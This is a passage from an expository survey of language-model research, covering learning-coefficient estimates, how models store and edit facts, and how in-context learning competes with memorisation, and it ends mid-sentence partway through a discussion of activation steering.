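Baker and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of a language model with the same design as Hoogland and colleagues' and about 3 million weights, then looked for the main patterns in the results. The strongest pattern was common to all heads and related to where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs they examined, but it accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer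 and 0.4% in the second. Researchers had already identified these heads by other means, so the experiment confirms that the method can recover a known structure.

### Larger models in 2026

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters. One contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contains endings such as "'m" and "'ve". To explain the clusters, they applied the singular value decomposition used in the theory of linear networks to a table of contexts and next tokens. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons load on similar modes, and should therefore have similar susceptibilities.

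About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a 70-million-weight Pythia model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods are very different, but the other half of the clusters lack this support. The clusters also stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion weights, which suggests that they are not accidents of one small model. However, this provides little evidence about structures that exist only in the larger models. Baker and colleagues consider it an open question whether the approach can find complex structures in large models.

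Other researchers have estimated learning coefficients in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. Ji and colleagues point out that nobody had checked the estimates at that size against a mechanism identified by another method.

### What the sampler measures

Ji and colleagues made such a comparison in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. The task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings. They intervened on the finished model to identify a bracket circuit, which comprised 26 of its 144 heads and feedforward blocks. They then measured the loss landscape around every component at 154 checkpoints.

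Their first finding concerns the sampler. Under standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the immediate surroundings of the solution. A pull strong enough to prevent this left the estimate with almost no information about the loss. The strength of the pull matters even in a perfect bowl, where a direction with curvature μ contributes

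½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

instead of 1/2. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. With these values, a direction with curvature 1,000 contributes 0.495, one with curvature 10 contributes 0.25, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.005. In theory, all three should count equally.

Ji and colleagues therefore used only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged. Ordinary curvature explained almost all of the estimate in this region, with a remainder of 0.03% at one typical setting. The distinctive part of singular learning theory, its treatment of directions that are flatter than a bowl, therefore contributed very little. There was also no clear gap between steep and flat directions, so the number of directions that counted as steep kept growing as the sampling temperature fell. An estimate of this kind does not level off at a single value that could be called λ.

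Ji and colleagues also compared the landscape with the effect of removing each component. Across training, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in this effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when they used the typical component's effect instead, so it mostly reflects a trend across the whole model. At the end of training, estimates of λ ranked the components much as removal did, with a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. They tested only one model on one artificial task, and had not checked that the same circuit handles brackets in natural text.

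Defenders of the method can reply that tracking changes requires consistent estimates more than exact ones. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable curves once they had tuned the sampler, and varying the size of the data samples made little difference. One of Ji and colleagues' own results supports this reply. Estimates from the wide-ranging sampler tracked the model as it learned how far back the last unmatched bracket was, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the strictly local measures did. An estimate can be informative even if it estimates λ poorly, but then one can no longer use Watanabe's theorems to interpret it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of sampler settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

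### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The free energy formula compares solutions as the number of examples grows, while training moves a single network through the landscape over time. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it cannot jump to a distant solution just because that solution has lower free energy. The noise in gradient descent does not necessarily bring the network to the equilibrium that the formula assumes. Rubin and colleagues' account of grokking has a similar gap between theory and training.

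Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection as an analogy that motivates their choice of boundaries, and say that it is not yet understood in general. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Zhongtian Chen and colleagues trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, the networks switched abruptly between ways of encoding the input. The estimated λ also changed suddenly.

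The objection applies fully to predictions about when a switch will happen, but less to λ itself, which is a property of the landscape around a solution regardless of how the network reached it. In the example with solutions A and B, the figure of 8,100 examples does not translate into a training step. Another problem is that λ is defined only at a minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one. If the sampler reaches points with lower loss nearby, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

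### Possible uses for safety

λ is useful for safety mainly because it requires no prior knowledge of the mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues present it as an alternative to progress measures like those of Nanda and colleagues. A developer might examine a model more closely when λ changes while test scores stay flat. This could help catch problems like the regression model's, which became less reliable on unusual inputs while still improving on typical ones.

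So far, the evidence that such an alarm would work is retrospective. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the whole curve before they located the boundaries, and during training nobody can tell a brief plateau from a lasting one until the curve moves again. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes, such as learning to use examples in a prompt, to stand out. A dangerous ability that involves few weights might leave λ almost unchanged.

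The computation required is another obstacle. Estimating λ for all checkpoints of the 3-million-weight language model took about 200 hours on one graphics processor. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 estimating susceptibilities for a single checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-weight model, and they say that analysing a whole training run typically costs about as much as the training. Even so, they see no serious obstacle to applying the method to models with 10 billion weights.

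A more ambitious proposal is to use susceptibilities to choose the training data. In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet start from a desired change in a network's internal structure and calculate which change in the data should produce it. They report that, in several settings, such changes had predictable effects on the structures that formed. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which they wrote with Elizabeth Donoway, applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. A reward model may favour long answers merely because they are long. The method reweights the training examples to counteract this, then retrains the reward model, which has 9 billion parameters according to Ji and colleagues. A claim about the effect of this retraining is easier to test than one about a stage boundary, because anyone with both versions of the model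 can compare how strongly each prefers long answers.

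## How language models store facts, and what editing a fact does

A language model trained on the internet can answer many questions about history and geography from its weights alone. Nobody can list the facts it has stored, and it is hard to tell from a right answer how the model got there, because the training text may have contained the same question. Several groups have therefore trained models on invented facts, so that they can control how often each fact appears and how it is worded.

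### A hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used a program to invent 100,000 people. The program drew each name from 400 first, 400 middle and 1,000 last names, then drew a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer independently of one another. The employer determined a sixth attribute, the city of work. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked for Meta in Menlo Park.

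The program wrote six sentences about each person, one per attribute, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. In the basic version, every person had one biography, the attributes always came in the same order, and the name appeared only in the first sentence.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a transformer with 124 million weights on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", with their answers, for half of the people and tested it on the other half, counting only exact answers as correct. The training data included no questions about the people in the test, so the model had to get the answers from their biographies.

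### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

After training on the basic version, the model could predict the first token of the next attribute from the preceding text of a biography with more than 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million weights that had seen each biography 1,350 times also failed. Fine-tuning had taught the models the question format, since they answered almost perfectly about the people whose questions they had trained on.

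Varied text solved the problem:

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| One, with the attributes in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five different wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The few successes in the first row were mostly birth dates, which always came directly after the name.

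Two further experiments show that the model can learn to answer questions about someone with only one biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in the main training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with the basic biographies. They also added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, each of whom still had one biography, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the additional text apparently has to resemble the biographies.

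### What the probes found

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict all six attributes at several points in a biography, leaving the model almost unchanged. In the basic version, the probe for the employer was right only about 2% of the time until the token immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to link Meta to the combination of Anya's birth date and university, not to her name. A question that mentions only her name therefore lacks the context the model needs.

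When the model had been trained on five varied and reordered biographies of each person, the probes could read almost every attribute before the first one appeared in the text. A second kind of probe, which used the activity produced by the name alone, was accurate in much the same cases where fine-tuned models could answer questions.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so one successful probe would be weak evidence about how the model answers questions. But Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the training data, and across many versions of it, the probe results changed together with question-answering performance. They found the same pattern in biographies that a language model had rewritten in a more natural style. Well-known facts appear on the internet in many wordings, so the problem should mainly affect rare ones. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important text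 in several ways before the main training, because waiting until fine-tuning is often too late.

### Two bits per weight

Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) studies how many facts a network can store. An attribute drawn from D equally likely possibilities carries log₂ D bits. There are 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible birth dates (the program used only the first 28 days of each month), so a birth date carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. Partial knowledge also counts. If a model gives the right date a probability of 1/4, it lacks 2 bits and has stored about 14.

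The other attributes add up in the same way:

| Attribute | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

The city of work adds no information, because the employer determines it. The model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names occur, which takes about log₂ 1,600 ≈ 10.6 bits per person for 100,000 people. This brings the total for the whole collection to about 5.8 million bits.

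Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights on facts about up to 10 million people, then divided the number of bits each model stored by its number of weights. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. At 2 bits per weight, the 100,000 people would need about 2.9 million weights. A billion weights could hold 2 billion bits, or about 125 million birth dates if storing the names took no bits.

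By this rule, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. The storage figure is an extrapolation from models less than a tenth of the size, and the estimate of what the books contain is rough. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues, that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights to memorise all the facts in the database Wikidata with 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different facts and amounts of repetition, so they don't directly contradict each other.

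Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce the stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per weight. Models without any feedforward layers also came close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can store facts too, which matters for editing.

Capacity depends heavily on the training text. It fell to about 1 bit per weight when the model had 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000. (An exposure is one appearance of the fact, in any wording.) Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven eighths of the training text with "junk", biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn. At 100 exposures, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per weight. At 1,000 exposures, it rose to about 0.77. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

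They also found that putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the data contained no explanation of the token. A website's address at the top of each page might work the same way.

### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on uniformly random data. This data has no patterns, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised it. GPT-family models could memorise about 3.6 bits per weight.

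The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count all the bits a model retains from meaningless sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes. The model has to pick these out of English sentences and attach them to the right person, and grammar and phrasing also take up capacity. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how many facts a model can hold. The higher one is more relevant to whether someone can tell from a model that a particular text was in its training data, a privacy question that Morris and colleagues also study.

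Neither number holds for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a family of small transformers, using random labels, and obtained about 0.78 bits per weight. The paper notes that this is the most its models achieved on the dataset sizes it tried, not an upper limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* combines the two older figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight and uses the relationship between a model's size and the number of facts it stores to estimate undisclosed model sizes. Given that range alone, a model that holds 100 billion bits could have 25 to 50 billion weights.

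### A plateau before recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a transformer with 44 million weights while it learned similar biographies. They tested it on each person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed just by reciting its training text.

Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value is overall. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach without any information about individuals. It began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. This supports a statistical explanation, in which the model needs several examples of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person. The other explanation Zucchet and colleagues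 consider is a saddle in the loss landscape, as in deep linear networks.

The model was changing internally during the plateau. To recall a fact, a transformer first gathers the parts of the name, then retrieves information about the person, largely in the feedforward layers, and finally uses attention to select the attribute needed to complete the sentence. To test when the attention patterns form, Zucchet and colleagues saved them from one model at different times and imposed them on a new model trained from scratch. The new model had no plateau when given patterns from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because the model at that stage attends to the type of attribute and neglects the name.

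Repeating some people more often than others shortened the plateau, but too much imbalance led to overfitting. Training on a subset of the people first and then on everybody increased the knowledge in the final model.

The model began to invent confident wrong answers about people who were not in the training data just as it started to recall facts about those who were. Suppose there are 300 equally common universities. A model that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of 8.2 bits for an unknown person. If it instead puts 90% on one university at random and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is about 11.5 bits, which is worse than that of a model with no knowledge of individuals. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model was less confident on average about unknown people than about known ones. That difference might help to detect invented answers, but it is only an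 average, so it can't be used to tell whether a single answer is invented.

### Thresholds in mixed training data

Real training data contain far more ordinary web text than dense factual text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web pages and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million weights memorised almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of the text, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a model with 410 million weights stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. When the share was fixed, there was a similar threshold in model size.

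Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Lack of space cannot be the reason, because the biographies would need about 16 million bits, at about 50 bits per person, and 70 million weights could hold 140 million bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for capacity. An ideal learner spends each unit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose that the loss on web text is 1/m when the model devotes m units to it, and that each unit devoted to biographies lowers their loss by 0.001. If r is the share of biographies, the model should turn to them only when

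(1 − r)/m² < 0.001r

For r = 0.1 this happens at m ≈ 95, and for r = 0.2 at m ≈ 63. A model with 80 units therefore learns no biographies at a share of 10%, but uses about 17 units for them at 20%. These numbers are invented, but the theory of Gu and colleagues has the same structure. It predicts that the critical share follows a power law in model size, and they confirmed this on the biographies and on facts from Wikipedia.

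The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to drop half of the biographies at random while keeping their total share at 10%. Each remaining biography then appears twice as often, which doubles the value of storing it. In the example, the threshold falls to 67 units, so the model with 80 units starts to learn. Gu and colleagues found that models did memorise more facts from such a reduced set. Rewriting the facts more compactly also worked.

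The thresholds appear in the loss as well as in accuracy, so they are not just an effect of scoring whole answers. They also seem to conflict with the milder harm from junk at 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. The results probably differ because the junk biographies contained little that a model could usefully store, whereas web text always offers more to learn.

### How an editing method changes a fact

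Facts change, and models learn some of them wrongly. Knowledge editing alters a chosen fact by calculating a small change to the weights, without retraining the model. A popular method, ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a matrix W in a feedforward layer as a lookup table. The subject of the fact produces a vector k*, the key, and the table returns the vector Wk*, the value, from which later layers produce the answer. ROME searches for a value v* that leads to the new answer, then replaces W with

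W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C describes how keys vary across ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*, so the edit succeeds.

The formula also shows how an edit can affect other facts. If C is the identity matrix and k* has length 1, the value for any other key k changes by

(v* − Wk*)(k* · k)

A key at right angles to k* is unaffected, and a key with an overlap of 0.3 receives 30% of the change. Side effects should therefore grow with the overlap between keys and with the distance between the old value and the new one. C reduces the overlap with common keys, but when a layer has many more keys than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles to one another.

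### One edit in a ring of 2,048 entities

Earlier studies had found that edited models forget unrelated facts and reason less well. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) investigated why, using artificial data with a known structure. They arranged the same 2,048 numbered entities in three random circular orders. Each order has eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four places away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on random walks that alternate between entities and relations.

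Many of these facts imply others. If entity 7 sits directly clockwise of entity 3, for example, then 3 sits directly anticlockwise of 7. Nishi and colleagues left some implied facts out of the training text, but the model inferred them with 94% to 99% accuracy, about as well as it recalled facts it had seen. It combined two relations correctly in 79% to 94% of cases. A projection of its internal activity showed the entities in a ring that matched the seating plan.

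They then used ROME to insert false neighbours. The edit distance d is the number of places between the true neighbour and the false one. To measure the damage to the geometry, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities' representations before the edit (D) and after it (D′):

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

Here ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. R is zero if every distance stays the same. The table gives averages for the seating plan that ROME was supposed to leave intact:

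| Edit distance d | Change in recall, percentage points | Change in combining two relations, percentage points | Distortion R, relative to d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −5 | 1 |
| 2 | −67 | −71 | 12 |
| 3 | −75 | −79 | 14 |
| 4 | −75 | −79 | 15 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. Most of the distortion appears between distances 1 and 2, and it levels off at greater distances. Three other editing methods gave the same relationship between distance and distortion.

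Using ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly also did harm, lowering recall by about 22 points on average and the ability to combine relations by about 30. Across these edits, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy.

This correlation does not establish that the distorted geometry causes the errors. Nishi and colleagues argue that choosing a larger edit distance comes close to intervening on the geometry, though they do not claim a formal proof. But a larger edit also changes the weights more, which could damage recall in some other way. A stronger test would restore the ring while keeping the edited fact, then check whether accuracy returns.

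The size of the damage is probably specific to this model, which has only 24 dimensions to represent 2,048 entities and three orders. Keys should overlap much less in a large model.

### Months in a pretrained model

Large language models also represent months and weekdays in rings. Nishi and colleagues therefore edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. January plus eight months is September, and an edit might change the answer to August, July or June, which are at distances d = 1, 2 and 3 from the correct answer. For each distance, they made 36 edits in batches of four using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once. They made repeated edits because earlier work had detected damage in large models most consistently with this method.

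As the edit distance grew, the ring of months became more distorted and the model did gradually worse on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, behaved similarly. The pattern therefore extends beyond the toy model, but these tests covered only one small family of concepts. The distorted ring alone probably does not explain the lower scores, because few questions in a general test depend on the order of the months. The edits may have disturbed other representations as well.

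### Correcting and removing knowledge

Producing the desired answer is the easiest test for an edit to pass. Developers also need to check facts that follow from the edited one, unrelated facts and general reasoning. Nishi and colleagues suggest trying editing methods on their small graphs first, since developers should not trust a method in large models if it fails there. This test takes little compute, but it may reject methods that would work in a model with more capacity.

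When researchers edit a real-world fact in a model, it is often unclear what else should change. If they replace Michael Jordan with Reggie Miller as the winner of the NBA's 1998 Most Valuable Player award, should the model also place Miller on Jordan's team? Without an answer, researchers cannot cleanly separate damage from intended consequences.

In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning on biographies of new people erased much of the information the model had stored about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the damage is probably in the feedforward layers. Mixing in old biographies prevented only some of the loss. Nishi and colleagues point to two alternatives: fine-tuning on many synthetic documents that contain the new fact, and retrieval, which supplies the fact in the prompt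 and leaves the weights unchanged.

Removing a fact is harder to verify than correcting one. Allen-Zhu and Li's first model failed about 90% of the questions about its test people, yet it could complete their biographies almost perfectly. An evaluator who only asked questions might have concluded that it had never stored the information. After an attempt to delete private or dangerous knowledge, evaluators should therefore also prompt the model with the opening words of the original documents, use probes, and fine-tune it further.

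Leaving the text out of the training data avoids these problems, but developers may first want to know whether a small amount of it matters. Small trial models are an unreliable way to find out, because of the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found. A trial model may memorise nothing from a rare source while a larger model, trained on the same mixture, memorises most of it.

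## How language models use the examples in a prompt

A language model can also use information that appears only in its prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations and one more English word, it will usually translate the last word. This is called in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change the model's behaviour but not its weights. Fine-tuning on the same examples would change the weights, so the effect would carry over to later prompts. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* treats the two as distinct learning algorithms.

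Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer on regression tasks, and it learned to infer a rule from the examples in its prompt. A model that appears to do this may be working out the rule from the examples, or it may be recognising a task from its training. The two are hard to tell apart on familiar tasks, but recognition fails on tasks unlike anything in the training data.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

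In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a task that separates these possibilities. The training data came from Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own randomly drawn table of probabilities. The researchers drew between 4 and 2,048 chains and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of 512 states, each produced by one of the chains. The sequences were not labelled by chain. Every training step used new sequences, so the model could memorise the chains but not the sequences.

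A model could collect two kinds of statistics from its prompt: how often each state appears, or how often each state follows another. It can also use these counts in two ways. In retrieval, it compares them with the chains from training and averages those chains' predictions, giving more weight to chains that fit better. In inference, it predicts from the counts alone. Together these choices give four strategies.

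A smaller example shows how they differ. Suppose there are only two states, A and B, and two training chains. The first chain repeats its current state with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2. The model sees 41 states, ending in A, and has to predict whether the next one will be A again. In a sequence from the first training chain, 36 of the 40 steps are repeats. In a sequence from a new chain, whose true repeat probability is 0.6, 24 of the 40 steps are repeats. The strategies then give these probabilities for another A:

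| Strategy | Sequence from the first training chain (truth: 0.90) | Sequence from a new chain (truth: 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from state counts | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval from pair counts | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Inference from state counts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Inference from pair counts | 0.86 | 0.59 |

Both training chains spend half of their time in A, so state counts cannot distinguish them. Retrieval from pair counts is exactly right about the training chain but badly wrong about the new one, because it can only choose among the training chains. Inference from pair counts is slightly wrong about both.

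### Phases of in-context learning

Park and colleagues used two tests to identify a model's strategy. In the first, they shuffled the states in the prompt, which preserves the frequency of each state but destroys the order, so it worsens predictions only if the model counts pairs. In the second, they gave the model sequences from a new chain and compared its predictions with the training chains and with an equal number of new random chains. Predictions closer to the training chains indicate retrieval.

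The tests divided the experiments into four regions, which Park and colleagues call algorithmic phases. Each is a continuous range of conditions in which one strategy explains most of the model's behaviour. The control parameters are the numbers of chains and training steps. The model retrieves when trained on few chains and infers when trained on many. With enough chains and training, it counts pairs. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly at about 64 chains, and models trained on more chains did almost as well on new chains as on old ones. This use of "phase" is looser than in physics, since it does not require the boundaries to get sharper as the system grows.

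At intermediate numbers of chains, a strategy can appear and later disappear. With 128 chains, the model started to infer from pair counts after about 600 steps, and its error fell on both training chains and new chains. With further training, the error rose again on new chains but not on training chains. Aaditya Singh and colleagues had reported in 2023 that in-context learning can be transient in this way.

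To explain the reversal, Park and colleagues described the model's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies' predictions, with weights chosen using only sequences from training chains. The average matched the model closely, and the same weights predicted the rise and fall of its performance on new chains. Retrieval from pair counts slowly replaced inference because it is more accurate on the training chains, which are the only ones that affect the loss. Retrieval took longer to develop because the model first had to memorise the chains' probabilities, which inference does not require. A chain with ten states has 90 independent probabilities, so 128 chains have 11,520.

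Park and colleagues found some support for this explanation inside the model, though they call the evidence preliminary. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from units in the feedforward layers after the model had returned to retrieval, but not while it was inferring from pair counts.

In grokking, the order is reversed, with the network memorising first and generalising later. The difference probably depends on whether generalising does worse than memorising on the training data. The circular algorithm for modular addition answers every training example correctly, so it does as well as a memorised table. Inference from pair counts only estimates a chain's probabilities, so on training chains it always does slightly worse than a model that has memorised those probabilities. Longer training therefore favours memorising on the chain task.

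Making the model larger also favours memorising. When Park and colleagues made the transformer four times as wide, it needed about 1,024 chains instead of 64 before inference from pair counts appeared. When the chains had two states instead of ten, this kind of inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Both results make sense if the strategies compete, because making the chains easier to memorise gives retrieval an advantage.

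The loss on training chains changed smoothly throughout, even while the model was losing its ability to handle new ones. A developer would notice this only by testing on tasks that were not in the training data. Park and colleagues suggest that developers could choose the data mix, architecture and training length to favour strategies that generalise, even if others reach a lower loss.

### Fit against complexity

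Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed a formula for this competition. They considered only two strategies, memorising the training tasks and generalising beyond them, which correspond to retrieval and inference. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws, linear regression, and classifying items from labelled examples. For each kind, they varied the number of different tasks in the training data.

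Both strategies can be seen as Bayesian, but they start from different prior probabilities, the ones a Bayesian learner assigns before it sees any data. The memorising strategy assigns prior probability only to the tasks that occurred in training, while the generalising one spreads it over all tasks that could have occurred. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the same reasoning a second time, to training itself, and treat the two strategies as hypotheses whose probabilities shift as training goes on. After an amount of training T, the log odds of memorising over generalising (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are

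log odds = γ T^(1−α) ΔL − C

Here ΔL is the amount by which memorising predicts the training tasks better, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The exponent 1 − α is less than 1 because a network's loss falls ever more slowly during training. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data that each strategy needs and measured the size of the result. To obtain C, they raised these sizes to a power β, which measures how strongly a network is biased against complexity.

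At first the penalty dominates and the model generalises. The first term grows with training, so memorising eventually wins if it fits the training data better at all. The trade-off is similar to the one in the free energy of a loss landscape. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch:

T* = (C / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.5, γΔL = 0.1 and the penalty C = 5. The switch then comes at T* = 50² = 2,500. Doubling C to 10 moves it to 10,000. More tasks increase the penalty because there is more to memorise, so the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of tasks. With very many tasks, the two strategies may make nearly the same predictions. ΔL then approaches zero, and the model might never switch.

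Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, to the outputs of models from 11 training runs at a time, and repeated this for 72 combinations of settings. In linear regression, the formula accounted on average for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions. In classification it agreed with their answers 92% of the time, and in the urn task the rank correlation was 0.97. These figures include training conditions that the researchers had not used for fitting. As predicted, the time to the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, although the last two measured points departed from the expected curve.

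The fitted β was smaller in wider networks, so these networks penalised complexity less and memorised more. This agrees with what Park and colleagues found for Markov chains. The result does not settle how large language models behave, because they are also trained on far more tasks, which tends to reduce memorisation.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The formula covers only settings in which two strategies explain most of the behaviour, and it leaves out the earliest part of training, when neither does. The fits use only sequences from the training tasks. Compressed file size is only a rough measure of how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

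### A prompt as evidence

The researchers who studied Markov chains knew every task their model had trained on, but nobody has a complete list of these tasks for a commercial language model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) therefore addresses a narrower question: how much evidence a prompt must contain before the model switches from one way of answering to another.

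A harmless relabelling task illustrates the idea. A model has to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt use the three labels in a rotated order. Call the hypothesis that the labels are rotated c, and the hypothesis that they have their usual meanings c′. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

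The left-hand side is the posterior odds, which express how probable c is relative to c′ after the examples. On the right, the prior odds describe the starting point, and the last factor measures how much better c predicts the examples. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + evidence

A prior probability of 1%, for example, corresponds to log odds of ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.6. Bigelow and colleagues call the posterior probability of c the model's "belief" in c and assume it equals the probability that the model's answer fits c.

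If every example fits c and contradicts c′, an ideal reasoner would count each one equally, and the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples N. Language models do not behave like this. Earlier studies had found that a model's excess loss on the n-th example in a prompt falls roughly as a power law, A/n^α. Adding up these contributions gives

A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

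The evidence from N examples is γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1 − α). If α = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the evidence is 0.6√N, so four times as many examples provide twice the evidence, and the hundredth example adds about a twentieth as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues discount later examples because researchers had measured this effect, not because Bayes' rule requires it. The running total is similar to the one in models of how animals accumulate evidence before a decision.

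### Why steering adds a constant

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity. Bigelow and colleagues found the direction d by contrast. They recorded the activity at one layer for questions with answers that fit the concept, did the same for answers that do not, and subtracted the second average from the first. While the model processes a prompt, its activity v at that layer is then replaced with

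v + m d

where m is the steering strength. A negative m pushes the model away from the concept.

The effect on belief follows from the common assumption in interpretability research that concepts correspond to directions of activity. If this "linear representation hypothesis" holds, one can read the log odds off as a weighted sum w · v plus a constant. After steering, the weighted sum is

w · (v + m d) = w · v + m (w · d)

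The extra term does not depend on the prompt. Writing a for w · d and b for the log prior odds gives the complete formula:

log posterior odds = a m + b + γN^(1−α)

Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change in the prior. The number of examples that would have the same effect depends on how many the prompt already has. In the relabelling task, where N examples provide evidence of 0.6√N, steering that adds 2 is equivalent to adding 11 examples to a prompt with none, or 58 to a prompt with 50.

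### The turning point

To turn log odds into a probability, one uses the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

This is an S-curve. Log odds of −4.6 correspond to 1%, 0 to 50% and +4.6 to 99%. A step of fixed size in the log odds changes the probability very little near either end and a great deal in the middle. The turning point, where the two hypotheses are equally probable, lies at

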